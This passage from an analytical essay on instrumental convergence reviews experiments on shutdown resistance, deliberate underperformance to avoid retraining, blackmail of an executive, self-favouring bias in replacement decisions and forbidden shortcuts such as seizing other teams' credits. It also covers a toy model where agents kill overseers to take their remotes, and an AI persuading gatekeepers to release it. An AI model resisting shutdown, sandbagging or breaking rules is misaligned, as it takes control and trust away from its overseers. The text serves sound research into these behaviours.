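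The agent also has to avoid changing its goal by accident. Suppose an upgrade would raise its chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent if its goal stayed the same. With a 10 per cent risk that the upgraded agent would pursue something else, the chance of success is 72 per cent, so the agent should still accept the upgrade. With a 30 per cent risk, the chance falls to 56 per cent and the agent should refuse. According to Arbital, very advanced agents will probably be able to prevent such changes easily, so this risk matters most for agents that can modify themselves but cannot yet do it reliably.

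Few goals directly conflict with better thinking. Miller and his co-authors cite an exception from Bostrom, a superintelligent agent whose final goal is to be stupid. Easy tasks are a more common exception. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot win more often by becoming cleverer. Cognitive improvement therefore passes the checks when the task is long or difficult and the agent can change how it thinks without changing its goals.

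### Information gathering

Arbital recommends that an agent gather evidence when the possibilities it is considering call for different plans. Suppose the milk-carrier's car is now reliable, exactly one of two shops has milk, and the agent has time to visit only one. Getting the milk scores 10, or 8 if the agent delays the trip by phoning first to find out which shop has it. If the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the first shop has milk, driving straight there has an expected score of 7, so it should phone. If the chance were 90 per cent, the expected score would be 9, so it should drive straight there. Finding out which shop has fresher bread wouldn't help, because the answer wouldn't change the trip.

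If the call took no time, it could never lower the expected score, because the agent could ignore the answer. This makes information gathering the most widely useful of the four behaviours. Exceptions include agents with a final goal of not knowing something, and situations where others respond to what the agent knows. For instance, nobody gains by sending a threat to someone they know can't read it.

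The claim holds for so many goals partly because it is close to saying "learn whatever helps". It predicts more if we specify which information the AI would seek. Arbital suggests that an AI confined to a computer might study its human gatekeepers to learn how to persuade them to release it. That would help only if its goal required something outside and the gatekeepers could be persuaded. General curiosity does not pass the checks either. Arbital lists exploring many kinds of conscious experience to satisfy curiosity as probably not convergent.

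An agent can gather information for a reason only if it considers at least two possibilities and sees that they call for different plans. Otherwise it may still explore, but only at random or from a built-in drive.

### Competition and the remote controls

Competition can make agents with different goals act more alike. Stuart Armstrong's *Toy model* describes a grid with boxes, a flagged square and two weak overseers, who want exactly one box in the square. Stronger agents, each with one of four goals, move around the same grid. Each overseer carries a remote control. One remote can switch off any of the stronger agents, and the other can replace an agent's goal with another agent's. An agent that runs over an overseer takes the remote. The grid also contains winged sandals, which make an agent faster, and a crystal ball, which helps it predict what others will do.

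These objects stand for items on Omohundro's list. Taking the sandals represents acquiring resources, and taking the crystal ball represents self-improvement. Taking a remote that could affect only its holder, and never using it, represents protecting one's existence or goal.

Armstrong first considers each agent alone with the overseers. He then puts all four agents on the grid together and supposes that the overseers sometimes press buttons at random.

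| The agent's goal | Alone with the overseers | With rivals and random button presses |
|---|---|---|
| As many boxes as possible in the square | Kills both if it can get away with it | Kills both and takes the remotes |
| The exact opposite | Kills both if they threaten its goal | Kills both and takes the remotes |
| Exactly one box in the square | Kills both if they might stop it too early or cause more boxes to go in | Kills both and takes the remotes |
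| The overseers' safety | Protects both, unless killing one would save the other | Kills one and uses the remote to stop or change its rivals |

Armstrong says the single-agent results only mildly support convergence, because they depend so much on the details of the situation. When there are rival agents, even the agent that wants to protect the overseers has a reason to kill one of them, since a stray button press could switch that agent off and leave its rivals free to kill both overseers.

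The table gives Armstrong's judgements about what each agent would want. He did not simulate the agents, and he leaves out how they would bargain with each other. The results also depend heavily on the environment, because a random button press threatens all four goals. Goldstein and Robinson's agent would not object in this way to the remote that switches it off. If the overseers pressed buttons only with good reason, the agent that shares their goal might leave them alone too. Rivalry therefore makes self-protection useful for more goals, but only among agents that have something to lose.

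Resource acquisition varies with the goal and the environment in the same way, and it depends on whether more resources would keep improving the agent's plan.

| Behaviour | Goals it serves | Ability it needs | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Long or open-ended goals that depend on the agent's own work | Understanding what shutdown does and how to prevent it | A good successor, or overseers whose corrections help |
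| Goal preservation | Goals that the agent uses to judge the future even after a change | Predicting that an action would change its goal | Other agents that can see its goal and would reward a different one |
| Cognitive improvement | Goals that are long or difficult enough to repay the effort | Changing how it thinks without changing its goal | Easy tasks, short deadlines or risky upgrades |
| Information gathering | Nearly all goals, if the information could change the plan | Seeing that different facts call for different plans | Answers that cost too much or come too late |
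| Resource acquisition | Goals that the agent can keep advancing with more resources | Finding, taking and using the resources | Costly delays, strong rivals or nothing left to take |

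## How can experiments separate an instrumental reason from other causes?

An agent can have a good reason to avoid shutdown and still avoid it for some other reason. Suppose someone tells a language model to stop halfway through a job, and it carries on. It may have had an instrumental reason, since stopping would have prevented it from finishing the job. But it may have been following the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, playing a role that the prompt gave it, reacting to a suspected test, or acting on a built-in drive to keep running. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly notes that a model might delete important material because of a misunderstanding rather than because it is working against people.

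A single run usually fits several of these explanations. Experimenters can separate them by changing one condition at a time and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

| Explanation | Change that should affect the behaviour | Change that should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| It helps with the task | Making it useless for the task | Giving the model a new role with the same task |
| The instructions conflict | Saying which instruction has priority | Making the shutdown permanent, once the priority is clear |
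| The model is imitating text or playing a role | Giving it another role with the same facts | Making the behaviour useless for the task |
| The model suspects a test | Making the situation look more or less like a test | Any change that leaves its suspicion the same |
| The model has a built-in drive to keep running | Removing the threat of shutdown | Letting it finish the task first |

### The shutdown study

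In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they tested thirteen models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

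The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they also told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with the task, it still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only with an instruction that took priority over "literally any other instruction".

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from this result: there was only one task, it involved no significant harm, and the problem lay largely with Grok 4. The last reason holds only for the runs with an instruction to comply. Without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. But adding that single sentence greatly reduced their resistance, which makes a strong built-in drive unlikely in those two models.

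### Do ambiguous instructions explain it?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected the models didn't know whether the maths or the shutdown had priority. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition, and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown.

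| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| The shutdown warning arrives during the task | 7% |
| The prompt says beforehand that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| The prompt says that shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The prompt also says that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original prompt, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

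OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in samples of 500 runs. The 7 per cent in the first row can't be compared with Schlatter and colleagues' figures, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted even harmless delays, such as submitting the answers early, as non-compliance. A thousand runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

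The last row is strong evidence against a built-in drive. A drive to keep running for its own sake would persist after the model finished the maths. The threat to wipe the model should also have triggered such a drive, but it had no effect.

Neither result shows whether the cause is conflicting instructions or an instrumental reason. Once the maths is finished, shutdown no longer interferes with it, so both explanations predict compliance. Both also predict compliance when the user says that shutdown matters more than the maths, because this changes what counts as doing the job well. The two explanations can be true together. A model that is unsure which instruction has priority may choose the maths and then avoid shutdown in order to finish it. This fits Gemini's written reasoning, because whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its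 task or at least keep its progress.

The clarified prompt also included an instruction to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, mistaking this for the way to accept shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply.

Palisade's researchers also clarified their own instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it reduced resistance less than their wording did. They concluded that the models were too sensitive to wording for anyone to measure a mild preference for survival this way. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more when the prompt said they would never run again. This hints at a cause beyond the task, because a permanent shutdown disrupts the maths no more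 than an hour-long one. But such a dramatic prompt might also lead a model to play the part of a threatened machine.

### Narrow and general convergence

One reader of the Google DeepMind post thought "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. In his view, the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with their goal, but gave priority to explicit instructions. Users could forbid unwanted behaviours one by one, but would never think of them all.

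One author replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the *narrow* kind, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt the task it has been given. In the *general* kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The author thought instruction-following and narrow convergence could fully explain the results.

The reader didn't think the general kind was needed. If a model works out afresh in each session that staying switched on would help, it will protect itself every time without any lasting drive. The author agreed that this could happen but thought it would be much easier to control, because users could state in plain language which constraints override the task.

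The reader is right that the usual argument for convergence doesn't require a lasting drive. But the maths experiment tested it with only one kind of task, so it provides little evidence about how many other goals would lead to the same behaviour. Another commenter suggested replacing the maths task with a goal the model had acquired in fine-tuning, and one of the authors expected this to produce more resistance.

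### When a model misreads what the user wants

Misunderstanding can also look like self-preservation in tests that don't involve shutdown. In Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh's *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50 per cent would mean more training instead of deployment. It could score nearly 100 per cent, but it scored 50 per cent or less in about 60 per cent of runs. It seemed to underperform on purpose to avoid being changed.

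R1's reasoning suggested another cause. The prompt included the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and R1 often concluded that the user wanted a low score. Kroiz and Singh removed that sentence and presented the rule about scores as a note for developers. R1's rate fell to 6.5 per cent, and to 4.2 per cent in a second version. The same changes reduced o3's rate from 31.6 per cent to zero.

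They conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. It probably explains most of them, but both versions also made the threatened consequence less prominent, so a model that cared about deployment might have been less likely to notice the consequence or take it seriously.

### Suspecting a test, or doubting who is asking

Suspecting that a scenario is artificial can make a model behave worse or better. A model that takes a shutdown message for part of a puzzle may look for a way round it. A model that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models could blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. Claude attempted blackmail much more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning.

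In the maths experiment, suspicion seems to have had the opposite effect. Google DeepMind used a model to classify Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it didn't comply. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of those runs without the advance warning, and in 89 per cent with it. As a share of all runs, non-compliance without this suspicion fell from about 62 per cent to 2 per cent when the warning was added, while non-compliance with it fell only from 31 per cent to 14 per cent. The warning thus seems to have removed nearly every cause of non-compliance except this suspicion. To confirm this, we would need to know how often Gemini had the same suspicion and complied anyway.

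A model may also doubt that a shutdown request comes from someone with the authority to make it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests into recordings of coding work and let the models check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. They tested seven models in 63,000 trials, using tasks from two coding benchmarks and recorded sessions of real developers. The models failed to stop in 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of trials on the two benchmarks and in 1.4 per cent on the developers' sessions.

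In a smaller set of trials, the models could not verify the request. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.7 per cent when it could verify the request. Claude Fable 5's failure rate rose from zero to 23 per cent. This suggests that much apparent resistance comes from uncertainty about the sender. However, the instructions for verifying the request also explained how to stop, postpone or refuse, which may have helped too. Ignoring an unverified request can also be sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in data files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none.

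Some models kept working after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed shutting down because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In the developers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after a successful check. An unfinished task could explain those cases, but doubt about the sender can't.

One of the six wordings of the request said that the task had been cancelled and the work would not be used. In the trials with a signature check, this wording produced the fewest failures to stop on all three sets of tasks, as an instrumental explanation predicts. But without the check, the fewest failures came from the wording that said a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, which didn't make the task any less worthwhile. The wording therefore had some effect besides changing whether the work seemed useful.

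Biyani and colleagues also asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their average estimate was 0.79 for the developers' sessions, and 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks. The most recognisable tests did not consistently produce more or less resistance, but the three sets also differed in their tasks and software. We also don't know whether the tested models suspected the same thing as the judges.

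### The same facts in opposite roles

Migliarini and colleagues (April 2026) studied self-preservation bias by keeping the facts the same and changing only the role, from the system in use to its proposed replacement. In all 1,000 scenarios, the replacement had the better average score, by up to 5 percentage points.

A model that chose by tossing a coin would favour itself in both roles 25 per cent of the time, whereas most of the models did so more than 40 per cent of the time. It would also favour the other system in both roles 25 per cent of the time, and the full results for some of the models rule this out.

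| Model | Favoured itself in both roles | Favoured the other system in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 75.9% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 23.7% |

In the role of the older system, biased models often invented reasons to keep it, such as the cost of switching, but they dismissed those costs in the role of the newer one. The bias was strongest when the scores were close.

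Since the newer system would do the job better, this bias is probably not instrumental, and the model may just have been arguing for its assigned side. Migliarini and colleagues also had models compare the systems without a role. These neutral decisions agreed more with the ones models made as the proposed replacement than with the ones they made as the system in use, so the researchers attribute the bias mainly to resisting replacement. But the newer system always had the better scores, so a model that blindly argued for it would often agree with a fair judge. A more informative experiment would also have the model represent a system without being it, for instance as its salesperson.

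The researchers also added sentences to the prompts for two versions of Qwen3-30B. The table shows how often each version then favoured itself in both roles.

| Added to the prompt | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also give an answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
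| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The Thinking version's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so only its last figure clearly differs from the baseline. The Instruct version favoured itself much less when the prompt told it to put the company first, but it still favoured itself in nearly a third of scenarios when told to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign of a robust objective that competes with instructions, but a model that sticks too closely to its assigned role would give the same result.

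Researchers tested the effect of suspicion by altering the internal activity of a version of Llama 3.3. Making the model more aware of being tested reduced its bias from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, while making it less aware left the bias almost unchanged at 56.2 per cent. The model had little awareness to remove, since it had mentioned being tested in only 0.8 per cent of its outputs.

A low rate of bias doesn't always mean good judgement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared itself with real models identified by name, it usually agreed to be replaced, even by some that scored lower.

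The task can't explain every report of protective behaviour. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models protect other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive.

### Seven jobs with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices*, the benchmark by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues (May 2026), tests usefulness more directly. The table lists its seven jobs and the shortcut in each.

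| Job | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a financial ledger through an audit | Draw on a restricted reserve |
| Cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget | Take another team's credits |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use someone else's higher-priority account |
| Release software in stages | Override a maintenance pause |
| Save a model's training progress before a cost cut-off | Interfere with the cost or shutdown controls |
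| Finish an analysis before the machine is retired | Interfere with the machine's retirement |
| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Keep hidden notes for later sessions |

Some of the shortcuts resemble acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Others are ordinary rule-breaking, which the researchers included for comparison.

Ten models did each job three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition and 1,680 in total. After each run, a program checked the computer's state to see whether the model had taken the shortcut. The researchers changed two of the program's classifications after reading the records, which brought the total number of shortcuts to 86. They report the counts for the baseline and the blocked condition, and the other counts can be calculated from the total and the differences they give.

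| Condition | Shortcut | Runs in which models took it, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden but useful | 4 |
| The model is being watched | Forbidden but useful | 6 |
| The rules are vague | Unclear but useful | 14 |
| Success is critical | Forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | Forbidden but useful | 3 |
| The shortcut is permitted | Permitted and useful | 17 |
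| The shortcut is permitted but doesn't help | Permitted but useless | 1 |
| The approved method is blocked | Forbidden but necessary | 37 |

Blocking the approved method raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37, increasing their rate by 15.7 percentage points. We would expect this if models take shortcuts to finish the job. But blocking the method also makes the instructions conflict, because the model has to finish the job and the rules forbid the only remaining way to do it. The blocked condition therefore has the same weakness as the shutdown study.

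The *usefulness control* avoids this problem by keeping the behaviour possible and permitted, but making it no longer help with the task. The number of shortcuts fell from 17 when the shortcut was permitted and useful to 1 when it was permitted but useless, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. Conflicting instructions can't explain the difference, since the rules allowed the shortcut in both conditions. A habit of imitating rebellious machines, or a built-in liking for resources, should have produced a similar number in each. The models' suspicion that they were being tested could explain the difference only if making the shortcut useless also changed how suspicious they were.

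If usefulness made no difference, the 18 cases should have split roughly evenly between the two conditions, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 1 in this direction would occur by chance about once in 14,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent, and runs of the same model on the same job tend to have the same outcome.

Runs on the same job can resemble each other, which makes a result less certain than the number of runs suggests. The two Gemini models took the shortcut 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight. If every run were independent, the 95 per cent interval for this difference would be about 11 to 19 points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues allowed for similarities between runs on the same job and got an interval of 5 to 27. For the same reason, when many copies of one model act alike on one task, as in the July 2026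 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, the copies are not independent confirmations.

The study also tests a useless shortcut only when the shortcut is permitted, and using a permitted tool only when it helps is just sensible. Without a condition in which the shortcut is both forbidden and useless, the study can't measure how much of the rule-breaking is due to the shortcut's usefulness.

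### Why did the models break the rules?

The records of the models' actions provide some further evidence. With help from other models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 cases and judged that 83 were real shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of the 83, the model had tried the approved method first, which fits an instrumental reason. In 78, it connected the shortcut to the job in its ordinary messages, though a model's explanation may not match the real cause. People have not checked these classifications.

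In one version of the budget job, the approved steps left a shortfall of 500 credits. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the accounts later. Both models had the same incentive, so the difference must come partly from how much weight they gave the rule.

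How much weight models give a rule also depends on how clearly the prompt states it. In a follow-up on three of the jobs with the approved method blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules, an explicit statement of the rule for that job, and an official way to report that the job was blocked, which counted as completing it. The official report made the shortcut less useful by giving the models another way to succeed. The other two changes left its usefulness the same, so usefulness alone did not determine what the models did.

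Models took the shortcut in 4 runs at baseline and in 4 when success was critical, so higher stakes made no difference. An instrumental reason should lead models to take bigger risks for a more important job, but only if the risk makes success more likely. Here the approved method was open in both conditions and almost always worked, so the shortcut added very little however much the job mattered. A better test would raise the stakes while the approved method is blocked, which the study doesn't do.

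The researchers found 11 clear cases in the 1,680 runs where the model said it suspected a test, and it took the shortcut in only one of them. They could not detect suspicion that a model didn't express.

### From one task to many goals

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that showing a behaviour is useful for a task doesn't by itself show that agents with different final goals would converge on it. Each model's goal came from the job it was given, and the usefulness control changed only whether the shortcut helped with that goal. Such a control can show that a model takes a shortcut as a means to its goal. To show that the behaviour is convergent, experimenters would have to give agents many different goals while keeping the shortcut and the environment the same.

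The seven jobs can't represent a range of goals, even though their aims differ. The researchers built a different shortcut into each job, one that would help with that job. Three of the jobs account for 73 of the 86 cases. The models may also share a more general goal, since developers train them all to complete the work they are given. If so, the same behaviour on seven jobs could reflect one goal instead of seven.

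Mia Hopman and colleagues' *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (March 2026) also used realistic situations to test for self-preservation, resource acquisition and attempts by models to protect their goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, such behaviour was rare in these situations, but short additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently had a large effect.

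Both studies found that models seldom do these things in ordinary-looking work, but their rates are not comparable because they counted different behaviour. Hopman and colleagues looked for *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a harmful goal that the prompt did not give the model. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted any use of the shortcut, open or secret, and in nearly all of their cases the model used it to do the job in the prompt. A model that openly takes another team's credits to finish its work would count in their study but would not be scheming. Role-play also remains a possible explanation for the sensitivity to added text that Hopman and colleagues found, because a sentence that encourages independence may give a model a character to play as well as a reason to act.

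## How would a full test of one predicted behaviour be designed?

A test of convergence should look for one behaviour in one setting across many goals. The seven jobs used by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't fit this design because each had a different shortcut. For example, an experiment in an imaginary warehouse could test the simple prediction that agents will collect a reusable tool before starting their task.

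### The prediction and the range of goals

A robot starts at the warehouse door, and its goal is to move a given number of crates to a given bay as quickly as possible. Moving a crate takes 4 steps by hand and 2 with a trolley, but fetching the trolley takes 6 steps. Moving n crates therefore takes 4n steps by hand and 6 + 2n with the trolley. For three crates, both methods take 12 steps. For ten, the trolley reduces the total from 40 to 26. If the robot moved the first crate by hand and then fetched the trolley, the total would be 28.

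Before the first run, the experimenters write down that X means the robot picks up the trolley before it touches a crate. Every other outcome is outside X, including runs in which the robot fetches the trolley later or does nothing. If they left idle runs unclassified, they could drop them afterwards and improve the score.

They also state the range of goals and the weight given to each goal. If the number of crates is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40, fetching the trolley first is best for 37 of the 40 goals, or 92.5 per cent, which passes Yudkowsky's threshold of 90 per cent. If the range stops at 20 crates, the share is 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent, and X fails, even though the robot and the warehouse are the same.

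The environment matters just as much. The table counts ties against X.

| Steps needed to fetch the trolley | Share of goals that favour X, 1–20 crates | Share of goals that favour X, 1–40 crates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 85% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% |

The experimenters should therefore choose several distances in advance and justify them. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports a criticism of existing safety tests that would also apply here: when researchers find a behaviour by searching for it, nobody knows how common it is elsewhere.

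In a warehouse this simple, the experimenters can work out the best plan for every goal by arithmetic. A more interesting range of goals would include sorting, stacking, hiding and guarding crates. The experimenters would then have to test a random sample of goals, especially if they had to train a new agent for each one.

### Agents of different ability

A planning program is a convenient agent because the experimenters can vary how far it looks ahead without changing its goal. Suppose it chooses the plan that moves the most crates within that number of steps. If it looks 13 steps ahead, its best plan moves three crates with or without the trolley. At 14 steps, its best plan moves four crates with the trolley and three by hand. If it looks fewer than 14 steps ahead, the trolley gives it no advantage in planning, even if its goal is to move 40 crates.

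The most capable agent in the test is an exact solver, which finds the best plan for each goal, so its choices show whether X is convergent by Yudkowsky's definition. The experimenters can compare learning programs and language models with the solver. They should also check that each agent can fetch and use the trolley when that is its only task.

An agent that can use the trolley may still leave it behind because it is wrong about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find its way to a square in a series of mazes. They trained a second program to reconstruct the model's picture of each maze from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. That figure may overstate the role of false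 beliefs, because there are only four possible moves and a wrong one can easily be right in an inaccurate reconstructed maze by chance.

### How many goals?

Suppose X held for exactly 90 per cent of the goals in the range. The chance that 29 independently drawn goals would all show X is

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

and it is lower still if X holds for a smaller share. If all 29 goals show X, the experimenters can therefore reject, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that X holds for less than 90 per cent of the range. Twenty-eight goals would not be enough, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052.

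The experimenters need 46 goals to allow one exception and 61 to allow two. They have to decide how many to allow before the test starts. If they plan for 29 goals with no exceptions, find one exception and then add 17 more goals, the chance of wrongly passing a behaviour that holds for 90 per cent of goals rises from 4.7 to 7.2 per cent.

A test with 29 goals will usually miss a behaviour that is only just convergent. With 1 to 40 crates and a 6-step trip to the trolley, X is best for 92.5 per cent of goals, yet even the exact solver would show it for all 29 only about 10 per cent of the time. If X were best for 95 per cent of goals, the chance would be 23 per cent. Failing the 29-goal test is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is not convergent. A test with 180 goals could allow 11 exceptions, and a behaviour that is best for 95 per cent of goals would then pass about four times in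 five.

Repeated runs of one goal do not add goals. A thousand runs with ten crates would show very precisely how often the agent fetches the trolley when it has ten crates to move, but nothing about its other goals. The experimenters might do five runs for each goal and classify the goal by what the agent does in most of them. With 180 goals, four agents, three distances, and a trolley that is either useful or useless, that comes to

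180 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 21,600 runs

This is practical in a simulation, although training a separate learning program for each goal would cost much more.

### What a random chooser would score

Suppose the warehouse has three aisles, and the robot automatically picks up the trolley in two of them. A robot that picks an aisle at random then scores 67 per cent on average. With one run per goal, it would show X for 22 or more of 29 goals about one time in five, so a result of 22 out of 29 could easily be due to chance.

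Classifying each goal by the majority of five runs makes this worse, because the random robot takes one of the two trolley aisles in at least three of its five runs 79 per cent of the time. The experimenters should therefore put a random chooser through the whole procedure, including the scoring, instead of calculating its score from a single choice.

Experimenters can lower the success rate expected by chance by offering more alternatives. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, let them choose among five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. If only one of the five objects works, a bird that picks at random will be right 20 per cent of the time.

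### Making the trolley useless

For the usefulness control, the experimenters lock the trolley's wheels. The robot can still collect the trolley, but moving each crate now takes 4 steps with or without it. A robot that seeks the trolley only for moving crates should leave it where it is.

Arghal and colleagues used a similar control in their mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, gpt-oss-20b collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs. Most of the key-collecting therefore depended on the key being useful. The researchers suspect that the rest came from an association between keys and progress in games. Some may have been accidental, since the model picked up the key by stepping on its square. All these runs had the same final goal, reaching a square, so they cannot show whether collecting tools is convergent.

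Psychologists use similar controls to separate purposeful actions from habits. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes one kind of experiment in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then supply the food whether or not it presses. Animals that have learned that pressing produces food press less often once the food no longer depends on it. The orangutan in Mulcahy (2018), *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, hung up a raking tool mostly when he could expect to need it again.

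The control works only if the agent knows that the tool has become useless. A robot that hasn't noticed the locked wheels will still fetch the trolley because it expects the trolley to help. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of a similar mistake in research on people: if experimenters don't reduce a reward's value enough, they may mistake purposeful actions for habits. In the warehouse test, experimenters could ask a language model beforehand how long the job would take with and without the trolley. A learning program would need practice with both working and locked trolleys.

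It can also be unclear what a change to the environment has altered. *Why did my model do that?*, a companion to Kroiz and Singh's post on designing environments, recommends using several methods for this reason. For example, a model might treat locked wheels as a sign that the trolley is broken and needs attention. A second version of the control could leave the wheels free but place the crates closer to the bay, so that each crate takes 2 steps with or without the trolley. If the robot stops fetching the trolley in both versions, it most likely fetched the trolley before because it was useful.

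### Goals that the trolley harms

The experimenters also need some goals for which taking the trolley is a mistake. For example, they could penalise the robot if the trolley leaves its place. The penalty has to be larger than the number of steps the trolley saves. A penalty of 20 steps is enough for ten crates, where the trolley saves 14 steps, but not for 40 crates, where it saves 74.

These goals should be left out of the count of 180. The experimenters chose them because they conflict with X, so including them would add exceptions that the random draw did not produce. If the original range already contains such goals, any that are randomly drawn do count.

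An agent that understands the penalty but still takes the trolley when this harms its goal probably has a strong built-in drive. But leaving the trolley alone doesn't rule out a weaker drive. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that a test in which responding prevents the reward failed to detect habits in people.

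A weak preference is easier to see when following it doesn't make the route longer. In another of Arghal and colleagues' mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. That figure should be compared with how often the model takes the same route when there is no key, which would be 50 per cent only if it had no preference for either route. In the warehouse, the experimenters could put the locked trolley on one of two equally short routes and then repeat the runs without it.

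### Does the agent pursue its assigned goal?

An exact solver is built to pursue its assigned goal, but a trained agent may have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did. If 180 trained agents all learned to push things around, they would not represent 180 goals, even if each had been assigned a different one.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that can help. It shows how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. They consider cheese-seeking mice of every level of skill and find the one whose behaviour best predicts the real mouse's. Here it is a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. They take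 the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the real mouse's choices, and subtract the figure for a coin toss:

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The experimenters could apply this to the bay where the robot delivers its crates, but they should not apply it to the decision to fetch the trolley, because that is the behaviour under test. They also need to check the direction of the effect, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Very easy goals provide little evidence either way. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best policies scored lower on the measure, because many other policies would also have reached the target.

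The measure cannot replace the usefulness control. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect the final result only through an intermediate result, the agent appears at least as directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final one. If the crates were too heavy to move without the trolley, a robot whose only goal was to move crates could therefore appear just as directed towards having the trolley.

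Low ability can also produce a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by comparing an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

(actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

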